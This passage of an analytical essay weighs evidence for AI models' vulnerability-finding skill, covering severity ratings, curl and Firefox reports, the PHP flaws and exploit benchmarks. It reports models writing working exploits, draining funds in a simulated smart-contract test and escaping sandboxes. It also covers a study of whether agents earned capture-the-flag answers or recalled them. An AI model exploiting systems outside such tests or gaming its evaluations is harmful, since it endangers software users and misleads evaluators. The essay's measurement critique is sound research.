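or about 2.2 percentage points. Allowing about two standard errors on either side, with a small correction for percentages close to 100, gives a 95% range of about 84% to 93%. If the 198 reports were a random sample, the model's ratings would probably match the contractors' on the great majority of the other findings too.

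But the sample wasn't random, because Anthropic sends only the most severe findings to the contractors. Anthropic extended the result only to high and critical findings, so this wouldn't matter much if the contractors reviewed a representative selection of those. If they started with the most severe, however, they probably saw the clearest cases, which are also the easiest to agree on.

Suppose there are 5,000 more findings and the contractors would agree exactly with the model's rating on 60% of them. That is 3,000 findings, compared with the 4,450 expected at the 89% rate. Reviewing 2,000 reports instead of 198 would reduce the sampling error to about 1.4 points either way, but the estimate would still be far too high if Anthropic chose the reports in the same way.

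High agreement is also easier to reach when most of the reports belong to one level. If the contractors considered 85% of the reports high-severity, a model that rated everything "high" would match them 85% of the time. Readers would need the results for each level to know how much better Mythos Preview did. They would also need to know whether the contractors saw the model's rating before choosing their own, because people tend to stay close to a rating they have already seen.

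The contractors were security professionals, so their agreement is evidence that the ratings weren't wildly wrong. But they probably knew less than the maintainers about how people use each program, which often determines whether a flaw is dangerous.

### What curl's maintainers thought

Curl's maintainers have assessed two batches of Anthropic's findings and published the results. In a May 2026 post on daniel.haxx.se, Stenberg describes the first batch, which came from a Mythos Preview scan of about 178,000 lines of curl's code. Stenberg never had direct access to the model, so somebody else ran the scan and sent a report. It listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities", but only the AI had confirmed them, by rechecking the source code.

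After several hours of work, curl's security team confirmed one of the five findings as a vulnerability and rated its severity low. Three were false positives, because they described shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentions. The fifth was a bug with no effect on security.

Five cases are too few to give a useful accuracy rate, since one success in five is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 72%. The rest of the report was better. According to Stenberg, it described about twenty bugs in total, very clearly and with barely any false positives. In the three disputed cases, the model seems to have read the code correctly but misjudged what curl guarantees its users.

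Curl was also an unusually hard target because other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in the previous eight to ten months. Still, a community effort after the Mythos Preview scan found most of the 18 vulnerabilities that curl fixed in June, and many of them were presumably in the code that the model had scanned.

daniel.haxx.se's *curl on OSS-Scanner* covers a larger batch. On November 5, Anthropic's new scanning service for open-source projects sent curl 45 reports of vulnerabilities. It rated one medium and the other 44 low, so it can't have been trying very hard to alarm anyone. Curl's maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all of them low. They classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs at all. The last report was completely wrong, and the change it suggested would have introduced the very flaw it warned about.

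Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities". Some of the disagreement arose because curl had recently raised its standard for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability. Even so, the 80% share of ordinary bugs was nearly twice the 43% in curl's other reports that year.

These results also show that "within one level" can be a forgiving measure. Only four of Anthropic's 45 ratings (9%) exactly matched curl's, but if "not a vulnerability" counts as the level below low, all 45 were within one level, including the report that had everything backwards. The two agreement rates aren't directly comparable, because the 198-report check covered severe findings rather than minor ones like these, and Anthropic doesn't seem to have said which model the service uses. Still, they show that contractors' agreement on severe bugs is a poor guide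 to maintainers' agreement on minor ones.

In September, Luna Tong of Anthropic used the same service to find a much worse bug in curl, a memory error (CVE-2026-92392) that could let a malicious server run code on a computer uploading data to it. Curl's team confirmed the bug within hours and brought its next release forward by two weeks. The team rated its severity high, a level it had used only twice since 2021, but not critical, because a successful attack requires many conditions that are hard to meet in practice. An attempted attack would most likely cause a crash.

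In May, Stenberg called the excitement about Mythos Preview "primarily marketing". The September find is a good reason to be less dismissive of Anthropic's tools, although it doesn't make the 44 bugs rated low in November any more important.

### Three numbers from Firefox

Anthropic's work on Firefox with Claude Opus 4.6 produced 112 reports, found 22 vulnerabilities and led to two exploits (working attacks).

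| Number | What it counts | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|
| 112 | Separate reports that Anthropic sent to Mozilla | Anthropic |
| 22 | Vulnerabilities among those reports | Mozilla |
| 14 | Vulnerabilities of high severity | Mozilla |
| 2 | Successful attempts to write an exploit, out of several hundred | Anthropic |

The other 90 reports were genuine too, but VPN Central's *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.6 helped uncover 22 Firefox vulnerabilities* describes them as bugs without security effects. Anthropic began by checking each crash by hand, but Mozilla encouraged it to send everything in bulk, even crashes that might not matter for security. If Anthropic had held back the bugs without security effects, vulnerabilities would have made up much more than 20% of its reports, but Mozilla would have learned about fewer bugs.

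The most impressive of these figures is the number of high-severity flaws, 14. Mozilla assigned the severity ratings, and 14 is almost a fifth of the number of high-severity Firefox flaws it fixed in all of 2025. Of the other eight flaws, seven were moderate and one was low, according to Vulners' *Anthropic Finds 22 Firefox Vulnerabilities Using Claude Opus 4.6 AI Model*.

The two exploits came from a separate test that did not target real Firefox users. Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 the vulnerabilities it had reported and asked it to write attacks that could read and change files. The test cost about $4,000 in computing, and the model succeeded twice. Both attacks worked only because Anthropic had removed some of the browser's defences, including the sandbox, which limits what an attacker can do after breaking into one part of the browser.

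A low exploit count can mean that the bugs are harmless or that the attacker isn't good enough yet. When Anthropic repeated the experiment on the same bugs with Mythos Preview, the new model wrote working exploits 181 times, counting successful attempts rather than different vulnerabilities. Since the bugs hadn't changed, the improvement came from the model, and the earlier result doesn't show that only two of the bugs were dangerous.

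### How often do attackers use AI-found bugs?

Another measure of severity is whether attackers use a bug. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) compared 1,061 vulnerabilities that AI had helped to find with VulnCheck's list of vulnerabilities with confirmed attacks. Attackers had used 14 of the 1,061, or 1.3%, compared with about 1.4% of vulnerabilities in general in the same six months. Of the 126 published CVEs that Garrity attributed to Project Glasswing, attackers had used one.

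Going by these figures, AI-found bugs are about as likely as other bugs to attract attackers. With only 14 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8% to 2.2%, so a moderate difference in either direction is possible. The comparison is also rough, because the 1.4% figure is the number of flaws added to VulnCheck's list in those months, including old ones, divided by the number of new CVEs.

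The bigger problem is that the bugs hadn't been public for long. For flaws added to the list in the first half of 2026, the median time from publication to confirmed attack was 80 days, and Project Glasswing was only 84 days old on June 30. Attackers will probably use more of the bugs in time, and some attacks never become known.

The bugs may have been serious even if attackers exploited few of them. Attackers prefer widespread software that they can reach from the internet, and a third of the newly listed flaws were in systems for managing websites. They may never exploit a serious flaw in less exposed software. The exploitation rate also stays lower when maintainers fix flaws before attackers learn about them. Even a low rate could mean many exploited bugs. If 1.3% of Anthropic's more than 10,000 serious findings eventually led to attacks, about 130 vulnerabilities would be exploited.

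Garrity argues that AI bug-finding has been overhyped relative to the evidence and that its impact is "real but modest". This was a reasonable reading in July, because more discoveries had not yet led to more early attacks. The number of new CVEs had risen by 45% compared with the previous six months, but the number of flaws that attackers used within a month of publication had stayed at about 200, as in earlier years.

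### The PHP flaws

The strongest evidence that AI-found bugs can be serious came three months later. On October 21, 2026, PHP's developers fixed two critical flaws in the core of the language, which runs nearly 70% of websites. Tzadik, Tamari and colleagues (2026) explain in *PHP2Shell* that an attacker could take over a server without a password, or read passwords and keys from its memory. The flaws were in PHP itself, so a website could be vulnerable even if its own code had no mistakes.

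Officials from the United States to Japan told companies to install the fix or consider taking their sites offline, Sabin reported. Wikipedia and the message board 4chan took some services down. EconoTimes' *AI-Assisted PHP Research Uncovers Flaws as Maintainers Triage Reports* (2026) reports that CISA urged organisations to list all their PHP systems and patch them immediately.

Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors*, reports that several security companies saw attackers trying to use the flaws before the patches came out. Somebody had leaked details before the planned announcement, according to Alspach (2026), in *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation*. At that point, nobody had established how many organisations the attackers had broken into. OffSeq, a site that summarises security threats, has since listed confirmed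 attacks, including some on Palo Alto Networks devices, but its brief summary is weak evidence of how much damage they did.

The coverage disagreed about the flaws' age, though this doesn't affect how dangerous they were. Tzadik and colleagues write that the flaws had existed "for decades", although the oldest affected version they name dates from 2012. Tom's Hardware calls the problem a "two-year-old bug" in the headline of *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws*, presumably counting from Mihail Kirov's audit.

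Several groups deserve credit for the discovery:

- **Kirov's audit** had already reported the defect about two years earlier.
- **Calif**, a security company, identified one of the critical flaws with GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, which describes the company's programme for securing open-source software.
- **Wiz**, a security company owned by Google, independently found and reported both. Tzadik and colleagues, who work there, say that "frontier AI" helped them find the flaws and let them build attacks for several popular web programs in hours.
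- **PHP's maintainers** led the work on the fixes. Their patch removes the underlying problem, so it also covers variants that nobody has reported yet.

Forlini (2026) writes in *AI helped discover the PHP vulnerability* that OpenAI's model "played a key role". That seems fair for Calif's find, though it doesn't specify how much direction the researchers gave the model. GPT-5.6 Sol shouldn't be credited with both discoveries, since Wiz worked separately and doesn't name the models it used.

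The models seem to have helped most by showing how serious the flaws were. Tzadik and colleagues write that an attack required combining several flaws, then testing and debugging extensively for each target, which was close to the limit of what human researchers could practically do. Wiz benefits from making its research sound difficult, but Kirov's audit supports this account because it had classed part of the problem as only a crash. A bug can become more severe without any change to the code if somebody works out a better attack.

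### Does severity measure skill?

None of the CVSS questions is about how hard a bug was to find. The one about conditions outside the attacker's control applies to carrying out an attack, which can be easy even if the flaw took decades to discover.

A severe bug can be easier to recognise than a less severe one. The FreeBSD bug was far more severe than the OpenBSD bug, but the replications with weaker models suggest that the OpenBSD bug was much harder to recognise.

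How much harm a bug can do depends largely on where it is. Copying too much data into a fixed space may be disastrous in a server that accepts requests from anyone, but trivial in a tool that only reads its owner's files. Finding the mistake may take a model the same work in either program. A developer can also raise the average severity of the bugs it finds just by searching software exposed to the internet.

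A bug's severity is better evidence of a model's skill if the model had to demonstrate it by writing a working attack, which requires abilities that spotting a suspicious line of code doesn't. Opus 4.6 wrote two Firefox exploits and Mythos Preview wrote 181, which is evidence that Mythos Preview was much stronger in those abilities. The PHP attacks required similar abilities, but the models worked on them with experienced researchers.

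Judging severity correctly is also a skill, and it helps maintainers decide what to fix first. Mythos Preview did it well when it ranked the FreeBSD flaw above everything else it had found there. Curl had a worse experience, and Stenberg writes that AI models are still bad at telling a bug from a vulnerability and at choosing a severity level, though he adds that human reporters have the same problem.

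## Which tests measure the skill better?

A fairly simple test could measure a model's skill better than a bug's age or severity, which are both weak measures. A company could pick 100 programs in advance, run the model once on each, and publish all of its bug reports. Even if the oldest bug found were only two years old, readers would learn more about the model than they would from a 27-year-old bug found in a much larger search.

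### What a good test needs

A test like this should meet five conditions:

- The testers fix the targets before the search starts, so they can't pick the programs where the model happened to do well.
- They count every attempt, including the ones that find nothing.
- They report false positives, because a model that flags everything misses nothing.
- The answers are absent from the model's training data.
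- People or older tools search the same targets at the same cost.

A better test also compares the model with human reviewers on the same budget, which is easy to neglect. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD cost just under $20,000, enough to hire a reviewer for about 100 hours at $200 an hour. The model did very well if good reviewers usually find two bugs in OpenBSD in that time, but nothing special if they usually find several dozen.

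Some of the conditions also conflict, because a test with an answer key uses known flaws, which a model may remember. In *OpenAnt*, Korda and Evron (2026), who work for the security company Knostic, therefore do without an answer key and judge their own system by the previously unknown flaws it finds in real software. They argue that the standard benchmarks are contaminated and full of errors, and cite a study of common vulnerability datasets in which 20% to 71% of the labels were wrong.

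The criticism of the old benchmarks is fair, but testers can also get a proper score from new discoveries if they choose the targets in advance and report the failures.

### Anthropic's crash test

Anthropic regularly runs a test of this kind on about 1,000 open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz. The projects have roughly 7,000 entry points for a fuzzer, and each model gets one run per entry point. The score is the worst crash the model can cause, on a scale from a basic crash (tier 1) to complete control over what the program does next (tier 5). Carlini and colleagues published these counts in April 2026:

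| Severity of the crash | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, each | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | 150 to 175 | 595 in tiers 1 and 2 together |
| Tier 2 | About 100 | (included above) |
| Tiers 3 and 4 | 1 | A handful |
| Tier 5 | None | 10 |

Mythos Preview crashed the program at about 9% of the entry points, and the two older models crashed it at less than 4%. With 7,000 runs per model, the gap is too large to be due to chance, even though entry points in the same project share code and so aren't fully independent.

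This is much better evidence of progress than the OpenBSD bug. Every model had the same targets and number of attempts, and more than 90% of Mythos Preview's runs count as failures. The ten programs it took over were fully patched, so it couldn't have succeeded there by recalling a flaw that maintainers had already fixed.

Nobody knew how many of the 7,000 entry points in the April version led to a bug, so 9% could have been nearly all of those that did or a small fraction of them. A newer version uses about 830 entry points in 228 projects, each with an input known to cause a crash. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model caused a crash in 78.7% of its runs, compared with 80.0% for Mythos 5 and 79.4% for Opus 5. Epoch AI gives earlier scores of 76.7% for Mythos Preview and 61.5% for Opus 4.8.

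The three newest models differed so little in finding flaws that the gaps could be luck. They differed much more in what they could do after finding one. Mythos 5.1 took full control of 17 targets, compared with 13 for Mythos 5 and four for Opus 5. Progress in finding these bugs seems to have levelled off over the summer of 2026, while progress in exploiting them continued. A series of announcements about old bugs would probably not show this difference.

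The plateau could mean that the remaining fifth of the bugs are very hard, or that some are impossible to trigger under the test's conditions. The scores also depend on where the known crashing inputs came from. If earlier Claude models produced them, the test would favour the kinds of bugs Claude models can find. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic again saw better vulnerability discovery with Mythos 5.2, released in November. Scoring that model on the same 830 entry points would be the clearest way to tell whether the plateau is over.

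A crash test also doesn't measure skill at finding flaws that don't cause crashes. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) points out that logic bugs, the kind of flaw used in AnonVul's tests, rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

### SEC-bench Pro

Anthropic's crash test is private, so outsiders can't repeat it. *SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers a public alternative with 344 vulnerabilities that developers have already fixed: 103 in V8, which runs JavaScript in Chrome; 104 in SpiderMonkey, which does the same in Firefox; and 137 in the Linux kernel.

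The model gets the old source code and has 90 minutes to produce an input that triggers the flaw. It must work without a fuzzer. The instructions name the part of the code to examine and the type of flaw, but not the faulty function. This is more help than Mythos Preview had with OpenBSD, and the replications with small models suggest that such hints can matter a lot.

Some older benchmarks give more hints about the flaw. Lee and colleagues note that the descriptions in CyberGym can name the faulty function. They group ZeroDayBench with the benchmarks that people have to build by hand from real CVE entries. In SEC-bench Pro, AI agents do most of the rebuilding of old software, so researchers can keep adding flaws newer than the models' training data.

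GPT-5.5 did best in the original study, solving 201 of the 344 flaws (58.4%). GPT-5.4 solved 39%, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 31%, and the open-weight model GLM-5 solved less than 4% (13 flaws). Scores have risen quickly since then. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September announcement of that model, reports scores of 85.4% for Astra and 79.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Scores from different testers are hard to compare. Neowin reported that OpenAI measured GPT-5.5 at 63.1%, almost five points above the score in the original study. Luck and differences in the setup could together explain the gap.

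The time limit had a larger effect. Opus 4.6 ran out of time on 208 of the 344 flaws. Among the runs that finished, it had the highest success rate of any model on all three programs. But that measure favors a model that keeps searching until it succeeds, because its failures are recorded as unfinished runs, so Lee and colleagues were right to make the overall rate their main result.

The choice of grader mattered even more. On the 137 Linux flaws, GPT-5.5's results would look like this under three different rules:

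| What counts as a success | Successes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Any crash in the old version | 116 | 85% |
| A crash in the old version and none in the repaired one | 52 | 38% |
| A crash that the evidence ties to the intended flaw | 106 | 77% |

Counting any crash as a success is too generous, because the model may have hit a different bug. CyberGym requires an input to crash the old version but not the repaired one, and this before-and-after rule rejects many correct answers. For example, an input can trigger the intended flaw and then crash the repaired version because the repair left a related flaw in place. Lee and colleagues instead had a language model compare the evidence from the old, repaired and latest versions, and corrected its few mistakes by hand.

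SEC-bench Pro meets the first two conditions well. It is weaker on false positives because a model succeeds with one correct input, no matter how many wrong ones it submits. The flaws are also public, so models may remember them from training. The benchmark has no score for human researchers, but Google paid about $1.54 million in bounties for 86 of the V8 flaws, or almost $18,000 each, which suggests they were worth an expert's time. The evaluation also found two previously unknown flaws in V8, one of which earned a $20,000 bounty.

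### Tests of attack-writing

In May, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, reported results on three harder benchmarks, which test how well a model can turn flaws into working attacks:

- ExploitBench has 41 flaws in V8. It gives the model the flaw and its repair, and scores 16 steps towards a full attack. Mythos Preview completed the attack for 21 flaws. The only other model to complete any managed two, and it needed a private scaffold.
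- ExploitGym had 898 flaws in a wide range of software, and the model again receives the flaw. Mythos Preview succeeded with 157 of them in two hours each, and Opus 4.6 with 15.
- SCONE-bench concerns smart contracts, programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. The model has to find the flaw itself and then steal the money in a simulation. Mythos Preview succeeded with all 12 contracts in the updated version and took $35 million, about $15 million more than the next-best model.

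Of the three, SCONE-bench is closest to a test of finding unknown bugs. All 12 real attacks became public after the models' training ended, so no model could have read about them. But with only 12 attacks, even a perfect score is compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%, and each model had eight tries per contract. The dollar total is also an odd measure of skill, since one contract that holds a lot of money can outweigh several that hold little.

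The other two benchmarks start from a flaw that somebody else has found, so they don't test whether the model could have found it.

ExploitBench is already too easy for newer models. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on it. On ExploitGym, Astra scored 42.4%, compared with 30.4% for Mythos 5.1. According to Epoch AI, ExploitGym's creators estimate that only 60% to 70% of the flaws allow a full attack in the standard setup, so Astra probably succeeded on well over half of the flaws that do.

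OpenAI worried that the models had learned about the older flaws in training, so it built a new version of ExploitBench from 20 V8 flaws dating from June to August 2026. Astra's score fell from 100% to 39.0%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. (Sol reached 11.5% when the limit on its number of steps interfered less.)

Memory may not explain the whole drop, because the new flaws may also be harder, and OpenAI warns that some of them may not allow a full attack at all. The new set is still more useful for comparing the two models. Astra scored about 1.3 times as high as Sol on the old flaws and more than three times as high on the new ones, even using Sol's better result.

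### How the model got its answer

Even a new test can mismeasure skill if it checks only the answer. Many security tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the tester hides a secret string, the flag, in a vulnerable system. A model that submits the right string gets credit whether it broke in, found the flag in an unprotected file, or remembered it.

In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) checked how often this matters. They ran six models on 240 exercises from four well-known collections and reconstructed each run from its log. For every flag, they looked for when the attack happened and where the flag first appeared. They counted a solution as genuine if the flag appeared in the target system only after a real attack.

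Depending on the collection, only 62% to 87% of the recovered flags passed the check for evidence of an attack. Requiring this evidence lowered every model's score by 17% to 23% and changed the ranking of the models. On one collection, the new ranking was almost unrelated to the old one.

This doesn't mean the models were cheating or relying on memory. Milner and colleagues reviewed by hand the 127 flags that appeared only in a model's reasoning, and found that the model had worked out 115 of them and recalled nine. In many other cases, the model got the flag from the target system without a visible attack, possibly because the exercise was flawed. The labels are also imperfect. Two language models assigned them, and security researchers who rechecked a sample agreed with 93.5% of the "genuine" verdicts and 86.7% of the "no attack shown" verdicts.

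The same problem affects ExploitGym. Mythos Preview captured 226 flags, but in 69 cases it used a different flaw from the one it was given. Although an attacker wouldn't care about the difference, it matters for a benchmark, so a language model checks each success and counts only attacks on the intended flaw. But Anthropic discloses that in its September results the model being tested was also the judge, which is questionable.

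Logs would also help with long-dormant bugs. The logs of the thousand OpenBSD runs would show how often the model opened the faulty file, and how often it then missed the bug. The log of the FreeBSD run would show whether the model mentioned Kerberos before it reported the flaw.

### Counts from maintainers

Maintainers can provide another kind of evidence by counting all the bugs they fixed, as Mozilla did with the 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150. *Firefox* (2026), from the free-software news site LWN, quotes Mozilla as saying that Mythos Preview is "every bit as capable" as the world's best security researchers. Mozilla added that it had seen no bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found.

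A count of fixed vulnerabilities, such as the 271 in Firefox, is less open to cherry-picking than a single bug. Mozilla decides what counts as a vulnerability, and the total includes dull bugs as well as impressive ones. Anthropic could still choose to publicise Firefox rather than a project where the model did badly, but one lucky run couldn't produce 271 fixes.

One reader of the LWN item pointed out that nobody knew how many false positives Mozilla had to discard. Another thought the 22 vulnerabilities that Opus 4.6 had found for Firefox 148 were a good enough baseline, but a third replied that a proper experiment would run both models on the same code under the same conditions. The third reader is right. Mozilla's total is good evidence that the model was useful, but it doesn't show whether a better model or a longer search produced the result.

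Mozilla's effort was also large, at roughly two months of work for more than 100 developers, according to *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026). pancake, the pseudonymous main developer of radare2, a free tool for analysing compiled programs, has had a similar experience on a much smaller scale. In October, Anthropic's scanning service sent the project 372 reports. pancake tested every one and found no false positives.

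If the 372 reports are a fair sample, the true rate of false positives is probably below 1%. By contrast, curl's maintainers classed most of the same service's reports as ordinary bugs. The two results may be compatible, because a crash can be real and still not matter for security.

The radare2 case also includes a rough comparison with an older tool. Before the new service searched the code, pancake had fixed everything that OpenAI's Daybreak programme found earlier in the year, and the service still found hundreds more bugs. But nobody set the two budgets in advance, and pancake gives much of the credit to Anthropic's scaffold.

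The number of flaws an AI system finds in a project is more informative when compared with the total found by everyone. AISLE's 15 flaws in OpenSSL would be most of the total if OpenSSL had announced 20 over the same period, but a small share if it had announced 200. OpenSSL is a good place to measure this share because experts examine it heavily and its maintainers rate each flaw themselves. A high share still wouldn't prove that AI was better at finding bugs. If one company runs a model on OpenSSL every night while human researchers work on something else, AI will find most of the flaws even if the humans are more skilled. Access also affects the results, since a model that only chosen partners can use will be credited only with bugs in the software those partners examine.

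### How the evidence compares

| Evidence | Targets fixed first? | All attempts counted? | False positives counted? | Answers new to the model? | Comparison at equal cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One long-dormant bug | No | Rarely | No | Usually, though a sibling bug may be public | No |
| Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test | Yes | Yes | No, only crashes score | Mostly | Other models, with equal runs |
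| SEC-bench Pro | Yes | Yes | No, one correct input is enough | Often not | Other models, with equal time |
| ExploitBench and ExploitGym | Yes | Yes | Not relevant, since the model receives the flaw | Only in the fresh set | Other models, with similar limits |
| SCONE-bench, updated version | Yes | Yes, with eight tries each | No | Yes | Other models, with equal tries |
| Capture-the-flag runs with logs | Yes | Yes | Partly, as flags without a visible attack | Often not | Other models, with a $3 limit per attempt |
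| Firefox 150 | One project | No | No | Usually | No |

For finding unknown bugs, Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test comes closest to meeting the conditions. It would be stronger if an independent group ran it, counted the false reports, and gave a fuzzer and some older models the same budget.

None of the comparisons in the table includes people. Mozilla's statement about the world's best researchers is an informed judgement, not the result of a contest. The same is true of an estimate by the security company Palo Alto Networks, quoted by Epoch AI, that frontier models had done the equivalent of a year's security testing in less than three weeks. Both organisations know what good security work looks like, but both received free use of the model.

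A fair contest between researchers and the model would need code that neither had studied, with flaws that the maintainers knew about but hadn't yet published. Each side would get the same budget, which would cover the researchers' pay or the model's computing. The maintainers would then judge the reports without knowing who had written them. A team of people using the model would also be worth including, because Calif and Wiz found the PHP flaws that way.
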